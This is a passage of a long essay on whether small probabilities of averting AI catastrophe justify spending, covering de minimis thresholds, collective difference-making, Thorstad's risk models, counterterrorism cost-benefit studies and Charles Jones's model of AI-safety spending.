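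Lundgren and Stefánsson (2020), in *Against the De Minimis Principle*, think this kind of problem is fatal to the principle that people may ignore sufficiently small risks. They argue that the principle either recommends ignoring risks that nobody should ignore, such as the certain death of a person, or can't be used by ordinary people with limited time and information. In *Can a knowledge threshold save the de minimis principle?* (2022), they argue that the principle must apply either locally, to one risk at a time, or globally, to all risks together, and that it fails either way. If it applies locally, enough negligible risks can add up to a certain death. If it applies globally, people have to track every small risk, which is the work the principle was meant to save them.

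Monton and Smith reply that a person should judge similar choices together. The pedestrian should ask whether a lifetime of not looking is too dangerous, and the researcher should consider the whole career. *Some thoughts on fanaticism* leans towards grouping even more broadly, taking together all the decisions that might kill you, since it hardly matters whether you die on a bicycle or in a car. Lewis reaches a similar view and relaxes his limit, so that the worry about mugging doesn't apply to a chance that reaches one in a million on at least one reasonable way of grouping the choices. Pascal's mugger still fails this test, because paying him repeatedly wouldn't make him any more likely to have magic powers.

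Grouping one person's choices doesn't help when many people each do a small part. Kosonen imagines an asteroid that will almost certainly hit Earth unless one of many defense systems stops it. Each system has a tiny chance of success, but at least one will probably succeed if enough are used. If every operator ignores their tiny chance to avoid a small sacrifice, the asteroid will almost certainly hit. To prevent this, the operators have to consider what they could achieve together, a requirement that Kosonen calls collective difference-making.

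One reader of a summary of Kosonen's work objected that this is poorly motivated for a utilitarian, because a person can choose only among their own options and has no clear reason to care about the probability that everyone's efforts together succeed. Kosonen lists several possible answers. Groups may have reasons to act that give each member a reason to do their part, or the right act may be the one required by the rule with the best consequences. Another answer comes from evidential decision theory, which recommends the act that would be the best news about what will happen. If other operators think as you do, your decision to fire is evidence that they will fire too. This works only if the evidence is strong, and your decision may be weak evidence of what a stranger on another continent will do.

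Kosonen doesn't need any of these answers to be right. If collective difference-making is acceptable, AI safety donors can count their chances together, and she thinks their combined chance is large enough to matter. If it isn't, people who discount small probabilities will let the asteroid hit, which is a good reason to reject discounting. Either way, a donor's small individual chance isn't enough to defeat the case for giving. Her argument does depend on the combined chance being large enough, and she accepts that people may be unable to affect some existential risks even by acting together.

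### What it costs to keep or reject a threshold

Discounting small probabilities can also lead people to choose an option that is never better than the alternative and sometimes worse. Kosonen compares two space programs that might extend humanity's remaining billion years on Earth. The first offers a 3% chance of two billion years and a 2% chance of five billion. The second offers a 4% chance of two billion and a 1% chance of five billion. Their results differ in only one situation, which has a 1% probability. In that situation, the first program gives humanity five billion years and the second gives two billion, so the first is better. But if the threshold is just above 2%, and you compare each program with doing nothing, you ignore both chances of five billion years. The second program then looks better because it has the larger chance of two billion.

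Giving up thresholds also has drawbacks. In *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, Beckstead and Thomas prove that every theory of how to value uncertain prospects has one of three unattractive features. Suppose, for example, that you can save 1,000 people for certain, and someone offers to multiply that number by ten in exchange for reducing your chance of success by 1% of its current value. That seems a good trade, and so does making it again. After 2,062 trades, your chance of saving anybody is about one in a billion.

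If you accept every trade, you give up a sure thing for a tiny chance of an enormous gain, which Beckstead and Thomas call reckless. If you stop at some point, you pass up a vast potential gain to avoid a slight increase in risk, which they call timid. The only other option is to say that each trade is an improvement but the last position isn't better than the first, which means denying that if A is better than B and B is better than C, A must be better than C.

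Monton's threshold of 1 in 2 quadrillion doesn't prevent either timidity or recklessness. Anyone who uses it is timid at the threshold, where a slight drop in probability makes even an unlimited payoff worthless. Kosonen observes that they can still be reckless above it, because a 1 in 2 quadrillion chance of a large enough payoff outweighs any certain benefit.

The philosopher Hayden Wilkinson defends recklessness, which he and others call fanaticism. In one of his examples, you can either save a life for certain or fund speculative physics that has a minute chance of making infinitely many blissful lives possible, and the physics has the higher expected value. But according to Kosonen, he shows that people who reject fanaticism must give up one of two appealing principles. Stochastic dominance is the principle that an option is better if it gives at least as good a chance of reaching every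 level of value, and a better chance of reaching some. Separability is the principle that events in a distant galaxy that you can't affect shouldn't change what you ought to do here. Collective difference-making violates separability, because if the inhabitants of many distant planets each faced an asteroid, their combined chance of success could determine whether we should try to stop ours.

Tarsney (2023), in *Against Anti-Fanaticism*, likewise argues that the intuitions against fanaticism are untenable in full generality. Opponents of fanaticism can reply that its supporters face problems too. Kosonen cites a proof by the philosopher Jeffrey Sanford Russell that stochastic dominance and full separability conflict in some cases, whether or not one accepts fanaticism. But these puzzles would give people a reason to dismiss the 10,000 careers only if the right threshold were above one in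 a million and people had to apply it to each career separately.

### Well-grounded and made-up probabilities

A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum's copy of Lewis's essay argued that very small probabilities can be perfectly respectable if there is good evidence for them. If an election affects a billion people and your chance of deciding it is about one in a billion, voting is as worthwhile as in an election a thousand times smaller where your chance is a thousand times greater. The commenter also imagined that astronomers had solid statistical evidence that a new tracking program had a one in a trillion chance of averting extinction, and would take the expected value of that program at face value. (That value would be modest. Counting only people alive today, it is 0.008 lives, or $36 at the malaria program's price.)

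On this proposal, a tiny probability is Pascalian when somebody has more or less made it up, so that it could easily be wrong by many factors of ten. The commenter drew on Holden Karnofsky's argument that we shouldn't take explicit estimates of expected value literally. When someone claims a gigantic benefit on weak evidence, we should adjust the estimate heavily downwards, and adjust it further for more impressive claims.

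Rethink Priorities' *An Epistemic Defense of Rounding Down* draws a related distinction between low objective chances and low subjective credences, which reflect uncertainty about what the world is like. The odds in a fair lottery with a billion tickets are an objective chance, while the probability that a stranger has magic powers is a credence. Someone could reasonably ignore the chance of magic powers while accepting the lottery odds.

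The distinction puts the researcher and the government on the same side. In the invented example, the government's 1 in 100 is a judgement about how much AI safety work would achieve. The researcher's one in a million is that judgement divided by 10,000, and this average share is exactly as well grounded as the government's figure. A critic who thinks AI safety is Pascalian because its figures have no basis should also object to the government program, and would have the same objection even if the researcher's share were 1 in 10.

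Lewis agreed that the quality of the evidence matters but wanted the probability estimate to reflect it. Lewis thought that someone who finds the case for AI risk outlandish should lower their estimate, perhaps by several factors of ten, and then take the lower figure at face value. This makes people say how large their doubts are and prevents them from counting the same doubt twice, first by lowering the estimate and then by ignoring it because it is low.

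People may also choose their numbers to suit the threshold. Someone who wants to avoid a subject can make up a probability low enough to ignore. Yudkowsky describes how the physicist Leo Szilard tried to interest Enrico Fermi in the possibility of a nuclear chain reaction. Fermi called it remote and, when their colleague Isidor Rabi pressed him, said that he meant 10%. Rabi answered that 10% isn't remote if it means we may die of it. Yudkowsky suspects that if Fermi had foreseen this answer, he would have said 1%, or 1 in 10,000, to get out of the conversation, though he admits that this may be unfair to Fermi.

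### If nobody else acts

An individual can't assume that everyone else will do their part. Suppose there are 10,000 asteroid defense systems, each with an independent 1 in 10,000 chance of stopping an asteroid that will otherwise hit. If every crew fires, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 63%. Suppose also that the crews ignore any chance below 1 in 1,000 but, as Kosonen suggests, count their chances together. Each crew will then fire if all the others face the same choice, but won't fire if it is on its own.

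This is backwards, because a shot is worth more when no other crew fires. When all the crews fire, a given crew makes the difference only if it hits and the other 9,999 miss, which has a probability of about 1 in 27,000. A crew that fires alone has a 1 in 10,000 chance of saving the planet, almost three times as high, so if firing is worthwhile for a crew when all the others fire, it is also worthwhile when none of them do.

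Some AI safety work is like this. If a technical researcher might solve a problem alone, other people's indifference makes the work more valuable, because nobody else is likely to solve it first. Yudkowsky similarly thinks that if a project has a serious chance of saving the world and nobody is working on it, you should put more effort into it than you do now.

Political work is often different because it can require a minimum level of support. A treaty may need several governments, and a protest may need 10,000 people before a legislature pays attention. Someone who expects only 50 others to join that protest has almost no chance of making a difference by attending, so it would be a mistake for them to claim one ten-thousandth of what the full crowd could have achieved. If they try to recruit the others, the relevant figure is their chance of persuading enough people multiplied by the chance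 that the protest would then work.

So a person can believe that governments should spend billions on AI safety while giving their own money to a malaria charity. The government can pay for the whole program, while the donor has to ask what one more donation would do, given what everybody else is likely to give.

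## Whether a higher risk makes an intervention more valuable

People who want action on AI usually argue that the risk is high, and their critics that it is low, but both assume that a higher risk makes prevention more important. Vanderbilt University's *Vanderbilt philosopher says optimism about existential risk is central to reducing it* (2023) describes this assumption as common and reports that the philosopher David Thorstad thinks a higher risk often makes prevention less important.

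If an intervention removes a fixed share of the risk, a higher risk makes it more valuable, because the reduction grows in proportion to the baseline risk. But whatever makes the risk higher than people thought may also change how well the intervention works.

Suppose a law requiring companies to test new AI systems for dangerous behavior would remove half of a 10% risk of catastrophe, or 5 percentage points. Researchers then discover that the risk is really 20%. If the risk is higher because companies skip more tests than anyone realized, the law should still remove at least half of it, so the law is worth at least twice as much as before. If the risk is higher because the tests miss most dangerous systems, the law might remove only a fifth of it, or 4 points, and so be worth less than before. When the risk doubles, a measure becomes more valuable only if the share of the risk it removes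 falls by less than half.

### Odds and log-odds

Odds are a simple way to model a problem that gets harder to solve as the risk rises. The odds of an event are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it doesn't. A 20% risk has odds of 0.25, a 50% risk has odds of 1, and a 99% risk has odds of 99. The log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds. They are about −4.6 for a 1% risk, 0 for a 50% risk, and about +4.6 for a 99% risk.

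A measure that lowers the log-odds of catastrophe by 0.1 at any baseline risk would cut the odds by about 9.5%. At a baseline risk of 50%, the odds would fall from 1 to 0.905. Probability equals the odds divided by one plus the odds, so the risk would fall to 0.905 / 1.905, or 47.5%, a reduction of 2.5 percentage points.

| Baseline risk | Risk with the measure | Risk reduction (percentage points) | Effectiveness |
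|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.91% | 0.09 | 9.4% |
| 10% | 9.14% | 0.86 | 8.6% |
| 50% | 47.50% | 2.50 | 5.0% |
| 90% | 89.06% | 0.94 | 1.0% |
| 99% | 98.90% | 0.10 | 0.1% |

The risk reduction is roughly 0.1 × *p* × (1 − *p*), which is largest when *p* is 50%. Someone whose estimate rises from 1% to 50% should think the measure about 26 times as valuable. If their estimate then rises to 99%, nearly all of that extra value disappears. Similarly, another hour of study may help a borderline student a lot, but it does little for one who is almost certain to pass or fail the exam.

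Real measures needn't fit the log-odds model. A ban that stopped everyone from building dangerous AI would remove nearly all of the risk, whatever its initial level. The model is more plausible for a modest contribution to a project in which many other things also have to go right.

### "Death with Dignity"

In April 2022, Eliezer Yudkowsky published a post about "Death with Dignity" that applied this way of thinking to a very high risk. According to *Don’t die with dignity; instead play to your outs*, he claimed that humanity was very likely doomed because nobody had a plausible strategy for aligning AI, and that people should maximize the log-odds of survival. (The post appeared on April Fools' Day, but a colleague explained, with Yudkowsky's endorsement, that only the title and the final answer were jokes.)

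Yudkowsky proposed measuring progress in bits of "dignity", with one bit for each doubling of the odds of survival. He had in mind projects that double a chance of survival so small that it rounds to 0% both before and after. Raising the chance from 0.1% to 0.2% earns one bit. Raising it from 33% to 50% also earns one bit, although it adds about 17 percentage points instead of 0.1. So a person can use bits to rank projects that start from the same chance of survival, but not to decide whether any of them is a better use of money than a malaria program.

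Measuring progress in bits, or doublings of the odds, shows how small contributions could combine. Doubling the odds ten times would take a 0.1% chance of survival to about 51%. The first doubling would add only 0.1 percentage points, and the tenth would add about 17. Yudkowsky told readers not to count on this. He wrote that he had fought hardest when survival seemed about 50% likely, because effort changes the outcome most at that point, and that he was now trying a little less hard. *Don't die with dignity* accepts the aim of maximizing log-odds but calls his framing demotivating.

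Yudkowsky also warned against assuming that a clever scheme will work just because everyone is doomed if it doesn't. Someone who reasons this way makes the scheme look effective by ignoring the futures in which it fails. He thought such schemes usually do harm, which would make their effectiveness negative.

One commenter made Thornley's point four years before he did. The commenter argued that the comparison with Pascal's mugging was fair if the chance of averting a catastrophe was as low as Yudkowsky suggested. They supposed that $10 billion would lower the chance of 10 billion deaths by 1 in 10,000, which works out to $10,000 per life saved, more than twice the malaria program's cost. The commenter would have withdrawn the objection if the chance of success were above 1%.

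Based on the table, someone as pessimistic as Yudkowsky has reason to look for a measure that would change the odds enormously. By 2024 MIRI, the institute he co-founded, was prioritizing policy and communications over technical research and trying to persuade major powers to shut down the development of the most advanced AI worldwide. A shutdown that lowered the risk from 99% to 50% would remove 49 percentage points. To value a campaign for a shutdown, MIRI would have to multiply those 49 points by the chance that the campaign makes the shutdown happen.

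### Thorstad's model

So far we have assumed that the loss from a catastrophe, *L*, stays the same as the risk changes. Thorstad argues in *High risk, low reward* that this is a mistake if most of the loss consists of future generations, because there probably won't be many of them if humanity faces high risks every century.

In Thorstad's model, *v* is the value of a century of human existence, *r* is the baseline risk, or the probability of extinction in each century, and *f* is the intervention's effectiveness, or the fraction of this century's risk that it removes. In the simplest version, which Thorstad takes from the philosopher Toby Ord, *v* and *r* stay constant over time, and the intervention affects only the current century.

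If humanity survives this century, it gets this century's value for certain, the next century's with probability 1 − *r*, and so on. Survival is therefore worth

*v* + *v*(1 − *r*) + *v*(1 − *r*)² + … = *v*/*r*.

The intervention lowers this century's risk from *r* to (1 − *f*)*r*, which raises the chance of survival by *fr*. Its value is

*fr* × *v*/*r* = *fv*.

Thorstad gets the same answer by subtracting the value of the future without the intervention from its value with it, which cancels out the risk. Halving a 20% risk removes 10 percentage points, but survival is worth only five centuries. Halving a 2% risk removes one point, but survival is worth fifty centuries, so both interventions are worth half a century.

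In a second version, the value of each century grows steadily, from *v* to 2*v* to 3*v*, as it might if populations or living standards rose. Survival is then worth

*v* + 2*v*(1 − *r*) + 3*v*(1 − *r*)² + … = *v*/*r*²,

and the intervention is worth *fr* × *v*/*r*², or *fv*/*r*, which matches Thorstad's result. Removing a tenth of the risk is worth half a century at a risk of 20%, but fifty centuries at 0.2%. A pessimist who thinks the risk is 100 times as high as an optimist does should therefore value the same relative reduction a hundredth as much.

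The expression *fv*/*r* also arises without growth if *f* is a fixed number of percentage points. Reducing the risk by one point is then worth 0.05*v* if the risk is 20% and 0.5*v* if it is 2%. Without growth, even cutting a 20% risk by a tenth in every future century would be worth only five-ninths of a century.

Thorstad concludes that people who call the risk high to show that reducing it is overwhelmingly important may be helping their opponents. His results assume that effectiveness stays the same as risk rises, and his conclusion is stronger if effectiveness falls. In the simplest version, the log-odds measure is worth 0.094*v* at a 1% risk and only 0.05*v* at 50%, so it no longer does the most good in the middle of the range. But effectiveness could also rise with risk. Thorstad (2023) notes in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* that a lower risk may be harder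 to reduce.

### If the danger passes

Both versions assume that the same risk returns every century. Many people who worry about AI instead expect a dangerous period, followed by much greater safety if humanity survives it. Thorstad calls this the time of perils hypothesis.

If the risk falls after this century to a constant lower level, *s*, surviving this century is worth *v*/*s*. That value doesn't depend on this century's risk, *r*, so the intervention is worth *frv*/*s*, which again rises in proportion to *r*.

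A longer dangerous period weakens this result, because humanity has to survive the remaining dangerous centuries to benefit. Thorstad considers a 10% cut in a 20% risk, with the risk falling to 0.1% per century once the dangerous period ends. The cut is worth 16 centuries if the dangerous period lasts two centuries, 2.8 if it lasts ten and only 0.1 if it lasts fifty. He compares a person who has a 20% chance of dying on each day of a weekend with one who faces the same chance every day for a year. The first should spend heavily on surviving until Monday, but the second will almost certainly die whatever they do and would do better to enjoy the time left.

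Most of the intervention's value in this model is proportional to *r*(1 − *r*)^(*N* − 1), where *N* is the number of dangerous centuries including this one. That expression is largest when *r* is 1/*N*. If the danger lasts two centuries, a higher risk makes the intervention more valuable until the risk reaches about 50%. If it lasts ten, the value peaks at a risk of about 10%, and at 20% the intervention is worth roughly 30% less.

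Thorstad doubts that the danger will pass quickly. He thinks the hope that humanity will become wiser is too vague to justify expecting a large fall in risk. He objects that an economic model in which richer societies spend more on safety treats consumption as the source of danger, when most pessimists blame technology. Settling other planets would protect people from asteroids, but he doesn't think it would soon protect them from a hostile superintelligence. *High risk, low reward* leaves out the argument that matters most here, that advanced AI could itself end the dangerous period by managing later threats.

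The blogger Bentham's Bulldog relies on that argument in *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks*. Suppose there is a 10% chance that humanity can reach a state of almost no risk, and a 10% chance that nothing else would kill us first. Preventing an extinction now is then only 100 times less valuable than if it guaranteed a safe future. Bentham's Bulldog thinks this hardly matters when the future might contain 10⁵² people. A commenter replied that the argument now needs another premise, that AI can eliminate the other dangers, which will put off anyone who doesn't believe in superintelligence.

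Chappell (2025), in *Rule High Stakes In, Not Out*, objects more generally that showing the time of perils hypothesis is probably false doesn't show that the expected stakes are low, because even a 1% chance that it is true could contribute most of the expected value. Suppose someone gives a 1% probability to two dangerous centuries followed by a risk of 1 in 10,000 per century, and a 99% probability to Thorstad's simplest version. On these assumptions, the same proportional reduction is worth more when the risk is higher, since removing a tenth of a 20% risk is worth about 1.7 centuries and removing a tenth of a 2% risk is worth about 0.3.

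The result depends on that 1%. Thorstad (2025) answers in *Epistemics (Part 10)* that the hypothesis combines several strong claims: the risk is very high now, it will fall within a few centuries, it will fall by a factor of 10,000 or more, and it will then stay low for perhaps a million years or longer. He sees no obvious reason to give this combination a probability near 1%, or even near 1 in 100,000. At 1 in 100,000, the hypothesis would add less than 0.002 centuries to the value of the first intervention. Chappell replied that his own figures were only illustrative, and that he objected to Thorstad setting the hypothesis aside just because the case for it was inconclusive. *Extinction risk and longtermism*, another response to Thorstad, cites Nick Beckstead's view that it would be overconfident to be nearly sure either that humanity will survive for a billion years or that it won't.

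Chappell is right about the arithmetic, but the probability still needs an argument. The full hypothesis isn't needed, though, to show that a higher AI risk makes AI safety more valuable. It is enough that the danger from AI is concentrated in this century, even if other dangers never go away. Suppose those other dangers pose a 1% risk in every later century, so that surviving this century is worth about 100 centuries. Halving a 10% AI risk is then worth about five centuries, and halving a 20% risk about ten. These values are far from astronomical, but they rise with the risk.

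### One century's risk and cumulative risk

A p(doom) usually covers a limited period, such as the next decade or the rest of the century. Thorstad's *Three mistakes* warns against confusing the risk over such a period with cumulative risk, the chance that a catastrophe happens at least once over a much longer period. If the risk is *r* in each of *n* centuries, the cumulative risk is 1 − (1 − *r*)^*n*. A 1% risk per century therefore gives a cumulative risk of about 63% over 100 centuries.

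Thorstad applies the distinction to Bostrom's claim that removing a millionth of a percentage point of risk is worth a hundred million lives. The calculation requires humanity's chance of surviving for a billion years to rise by 1 in 100 million. If the risk is the same in every century, it has to be below about 2 in a million per century for humanity to have even a 1 in 100 million chance of lasting that long. Many longtermists put this century's risk at 15% to 20%, so this tiny reduction in cumulative risk could require cutting the risk in each century by a factor of about 100,000.

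Removing the same millionth of a percentage point from this century's risk alone would be worth much less. If a billion people live in each century, as Bostrom assumes, and the risk stays at 20% per century, surviving this century is worth five billion lives, so the reduction is worth 50 lives instead of a hundred million. Thorstad thinks one-century figures are more informative because people today have little control over risks a million years from now. But if the danger passes soon, surviving this century may be most of what humanity needs to do to have a long future, which would make Bostrom's figure more reasonable.

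### If only people now alive count

These disputes about later centuries matter little to someone who counts only the 8 billion people now alive. *L* then barely depends on how dangerous the distant future is, so Thorstad's cancellation doesn't occur. With effectiveness fixed, an intervention against a risk ten times as high saves ten times as many lives. Thorstad accepts that some measures may be cheap enough to justify by their benefits to people alive today, and that his argument does little to challenge them. Nanda's argument from a 1% risk and Gowers's estimate for mathematicians are both based only on people now alive.

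The log-odds result still holds, because it is about how much of the risk a measure removes, not how bad a catastrophe would be. The measure in the table would save about 200 million lives in expectation at a 50% risk, but only 7.5 million at 1% and 8.3 million at 99%. At the malaria program's price of $4,500 per life saved, it would be worth about $900 billion to someone who thinks the risk is 50%, $34 billion to someone who thinks it is 1%, and $37 billion to someone who thinks it is 99%.

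## What cost-benefit models say once effectiveness is included

American counterterrorism is an example of officials spending heavily on a frightening danger without estimating how much of it the spending removes. By 2009, governments in the United States were spending about $75 billion a year more on domestic security than before the attacks of September 2001. Mueller and Stewart (2011) assessed this increase in *Terror, Security, and Money* using the four quantities in the rule *p* × *e* × *L* > *c*.

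### Security spending after September 2001

The Department of Homeland Security focused on the losses. Mueller and Stewart searched its reports and found no estimate of how likely an attack was, only words such as "imminent" and "persistent". They found only one published figure for how much any measure reduced the risk. When auditors asked the department for a cost-benefit study of scanning every US-bound shipping container, it agreed that a study would be helpful but declined to do one because of the burden on its staff.

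The department often ranked possible targets by giving each one up to 80 points for its vulnerability and the consequences of an attack, then adding up to 20 points for the likelihood of an attack. A target that nobody would ever attack could therefore score 80 and receive protection, whereas multiplying by the likelihood would have given it zero. The scale also left out *e*, so a high score showed that a target was important and exposed but not that guards or barriers would make it safer.

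Mueller and Stewart made generous assumptions about the missing figures and worked backward. They supposed that older security measures and the public's new vigilance removed 50% of the risk of terrorism, and that the new spending removed another 45%. They put the loss from an attack like the attempted car bombing of Times Square in 2010 at $100 million. For the new spending to pay for itself, the number of such attacks that would otherwise succeed each year has to be at least

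$75 billion / ($100 million × 0.45) = 1,667,

or more than four a day. The new spending would avert 750 of them. The assumed effectiveness is even higher than 45% suggests, because the older measures and public vigilance had already halved the risk, and the new spending removes 90% of what was left.

In 2014 Mueller and Stewart revised these figures. They raised the loss per attack to $500 million, roughly what they thought the Boston Marathon bombing had cost, and raised the share of the risk removed to 50%. The break-even number fell to 300 attacks a year. By then, 54 cases of actual or planned Islamist terrorism had come to light in the United States in twelve years, and the attackers had killed 19 people.

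With a gap that large, a precise figure for *e* is unnecessary. Even if the new spending had removed all of the risk, it would have broken even only if there would otherwise have been 150 Boston-sized attacks a year. Since *e* can't be more than 1, a program that wouldn't break even at *e* = 1 can be rejected without knowing how well it works.

The result is closer for the worst attacks. A nuclear bomb at Grand Central Terminal in New York might cause losses of $5 trillion, and the spending would then be justified if terrorists would otherwise succeed once every 30 years. Mueller and Stewart point out that this means a 3.3% chance each year that terrorists obtain a bomb and set it off in a crowded city, which is more than Cheney's 1%. They add that anyone who thinks nuclear terrorism is that likely should spend the money on preventing it. A program might remove 45% of the risk from car bombs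 and almost none from nuclear weapons, so a single value of *e* can't cover both.

### Cockpit barriers and air marshals

Stewart and Mueller (2013), in *Terrorism Risks and Cost-Benefit Analysis of Aviation Security*, separately estimated the effectiveness of three measures against another hijacking like those of 2001. They started with the protection airlines already had, assuming that each of eleven checks before boarding has a 10% chance of stopping the hijackers, passengers 5%, the crew 10%, any police officers who happen to be on board 1%, and the hardened cockpit door 75%. If these chances are independent, the chance that hijackers get past every layer is 0.9¹¹ × 0.95 × 0.9 × 0.99 × 0.25, or about 6.6%.

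Further measures can only reduce that 6.6%. A second barrier, which the crew would close before opening the cockpit door, would stop three quarters of the remaining hijackings, or 5% of all attempts. Armed pilots would be on about a quarter of flights and would stop 1.6% of attempts. Air marshals would stop only 0.6%, even assuming that they almost never fail and are on 10% of the flights hijackers choose. Stewart and Mueller rounded the last two figures up and assumed a loss of $50 billion per successful attack.

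| Measure | Annual cost | Share of attempts stopped | Break-even frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second cockpit barrier | $13.5 million | 5% | One attack every 200 years |
| Armed pilots | $22 million | 2% | One attack every 45 years |
| Air marshals | $1.2 billion | 1% | 2.4 attacks a year |

Without the rounding, the air marshals would need four attacks a year to break even. The detection rates are rough judgements, but the ranking doesn't depend on their accuracy. Barriers that stopped only 3% of attempts would still break even at less than one attack a century, while marshals who stopped 2% would still need more than one a year.

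Effectiveness also depends on what other measures are in place. Stewart and Mueller considered a package of cockpit barriers, twice as many armed pilots and a quarter of the present air marshals. Restoring the other three quarters of the marshals would cost $900 million a year and stop only another 0.1% of attempts. The extra marshals would be worth their cost only if there were at least 18 attempts a year. Similarly, an excellent new safety test for AI models could add little if companies already ran several tests that caught the same failures.

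Some people dispute this whole approach. The columnist Justin Fox, whose argument is discussed on the national security law website Lawfare, says terrorism isn't like everyday hazards because its risks are "fat-tailed", meaning that a few extreme events can account for most of the harm. A long quiet period is then weak evidence of safety. American house prices, for example, fell after 2006 even though they hadn't fallen nationally for more than 50 years. This is an objection to Mueller and Stewart's view of *p* and *L*, and it applies more strongly to AI, which has no record of catastrophes.

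Other critics argue that terrorists adapt to security measures, so analysts can't treat them like floods or earthquakes. Stewart and Mueller reply that many terrorists plan badly and choose targets almost at random. But if terrorists do adapt, hardening one target may just send them to another. That would make *e* lower than Stewart and Mueller assumed and the spending harder to justify.

A third possibility is that attacks are rare because the spending works. Mueller and Stewart calculate that security measures would have to be preventing more than 3,000 deaths a year in the United States for terrorism to approach the level of risk that regulators normally find unacceptable. They don't find that credible, given the plots that have come to light.

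### Putting a price on lives

Government agencies use the value of a statistical life to compare deaths with dollars. They estimate it from what people will pay for a small reduction in their own risk of dying. If 10,000 people would each pay $1,000 to lower that risk by 1 in 10,000, together they would pay $10 million to prevent one expected death, which is the value of a statistical life. American agencies rely mainly on the extra wages workers receive for dangerous jobs. *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, by Shulman and Thornley, gives the US Department of Transportation's main figure for 2021 as $11.8 million, within a range of about $7 million to $16.5 million.

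At $10 million a life, a 1% chance that all 340 million Americans die is an expected loss of $34 trillion. Analysts can use this figure to put AI precautions through the same cost-benefit test as air marshals, without counting future generations or anyone abroad.

### Jones's model

The economist Charles Jones uses the value of a statistical life to ask how much the United States should spend on reducing the risk of extinction from AI. He starts from the Covid-19 pandemic, when Americans gave up about 4% of a year's GDP in response to a mortality risk of about 0.3%. Many experts put the risk from AI at least that high. Without including *e*, the comparison suggests a similar sacrifice could be reasonable. In slides from August 2025, Jones follows it with the note "Incomplete so far: how effective is mitigation?"

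His model adds the missing quantity. Americans divide their income between consumption and prevention for *T* years, which is ten in the baseline case. At the end of that time, AI either kills everyone or never will. If they have spent a total of *G* years' worth of GDP on prevention, the risk of extinction is

(1 − φ)δ₀ + φδ₀(1 − ξ)^*G*.

(Jones writes the last factor as an exponential, which comes to the same thing.) Here δ₀ is the baseline risk. φ is the share of that risk that spending can ever remove, and the rest remains however much people spend. ξ is the share of the removable part that one year's GDP would eliminate. The effectiveness of the spending is therefore

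*e* = φ × (1 − (1 − ξ)^*G*).

Jones sets δ₀ at 1% and both φ and ξ at 0.5. Spending a year's worth of GDP then lowers the risk from 1% to 0.75%, spending a second year's worth lowers it to 0.625%, and no amount of money can bring it below 0.5%. Returns diminish in this way if people adopt the most cost-effective measures first. Mueller and Stewart cite a study of shopping centers in which asking people to report suspicious packages cut the risk of terrorism by 60%, while searching bags at the entrances cut it by 15% and is far more expensive.

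A reader on the Effective Altruism Forum commented that *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs*, a summary of Jones's work, seemed to be missing "how much AI risk reduction you get per dollar". The parameters φ and ξ provide this. Jones's baseline assumption is that spending about $29 trillion, a year of American GDP, would remove a quarter of the risk.

The following table shows how the best level of spending changes when one assumption changes and the others stay at their baseline values.

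| Assumption | Best spending each year for ten years | Share of the risk removed |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 15.8% of GDP | 33% |
| Baseline risk of 0.5% | 8.3% | 22% |
| Baseline risk of 2% | 23.2% | 40% |
| φ = 0.2 | 5.9% | 7% |
| φ = 0.8 | 20.8% | 61% |
| ξ = 0.2 | 7.2% | 7% |
| ξ = 0.8 | 12.5% | 43% |

Optimal spending falls more when either measure of effectiveness drops from 0.5 to 0.2 than when the baseline risk is halved. It also falls when ξ rises to 0.8, because prevention is then so productive that people can remove more of the risk with less money. Optimal spending is therefore a poor guide to how valuable prevention is, because it can be small when prevention works very well or very badly.

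### When the best budget is zero

In the model, prevention isn't worth starting if the first dollar buys less than a dollar's worth of safety. Jones calls the value of eliminating all the removable risk the "willingness to pay". In the baseline case, a life is worth about 120 years of consumption by the time the danger arrives, so eliminating the removable half of a 1% risk is worth 0.5 × 1% × 120, or 0.6 of a year's GDP. When spending is low, putting a small share of income into prevention throughout the *T* years removes roughly ξ*T* times that share of the removable risk. So the best budget is zero if

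ξ*T* × willingness to pay < 1.

With the baseline figures, the left side is 0.5 × 10 × 0.6, or 3. By this approximation, effectiveness would have to fall to a third of its baseline value before spending nothing was best. Without the approximation, φ would have to fall from 0.5 to about 0.12, or ξ from 0.5 to about 0.15. So at a 1% risk, spending nothing is best if spending a year's GDP would remove less than about 6% to 8% of the total risk.

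Jones doesn't know the true values of φ and ξ, so he ran 10 million simulations, drawing φ uniformly from 0 to 1 and ξ uniformly from 0 to 0.99. On average, the best budget was 8.1% of GDP a year. It was at least 1% of GDP in 65.1% of the simulations and zero in 33.1%. These shares depend on the ranges he chose, which weren't based on measurements. If he had allowed values only up to 0.2, the best budget would have been zero in many more simulations. The 65.1% therefore shouldn't be read as the probability that spending at least 1% of GDP is worthwhile.

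The August slides repeat these results. The abstract of the published version, *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025), keeps the main conclusion that spending at least 1% of GDP a year is justified in most of the scenarios considered.

### A problem with the ten years

The recommended budgets are hard to reconcile with Jones's own value of life. The average American consumes about $56,000 a year, so giving up 15.8% of that for ten years costs about $88,000. In return, the person's risk of dying falls by 0.33 percentage points, which is worth $33,000 at $10 million a life.

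The discrepancy comes from the units in the March 2025 draft. Jones measures the value of a life in years of consumption but counts ten years of spending as if it were one year's. If all ten years count as a cost, *T* drops out of the condition for spending nothing, which becomes roughly ξ × willingness to pay < 1. The left side is about 0.3 in the baseline case, or 0.4 without the approximation, so the best budget is zero.

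This means that $29 trillion is too much to pay to remove a quarter of a 1% risk, not that the United States should ignore the risk. With the correction and Jones's other baseline values, some spending is worthwhile once the baseline risk is above about 2.4%. At 5%, the median answer to one question in a large survey of AI researchers that Jones cites, the best budget is about 8% of GDP a year. At a 1% risk, spending is worthwhile only if ξ is above about 0.8.

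Smaller budgets may also be worthwhile if the first precautions are unusually productive. In his slides, Jones says it is "straightforward to justify" spending $100 billion a year, or about a third of 1% of GDP. Over ten years that comes to $1 trillion, which would have to remove 1/34 of the risk, or about 3%, to break even against an expected loss of $34 trillion. Jones's baseline curve implies that $1 trillion would remove only 1.2%, so the spending is justified only if the first trillion is about two and a half times as effective as the curve implies. It could be, because he chose the curve for convenience and has no data on what the first trillion would achieve.

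### Shulman and Thornley's case

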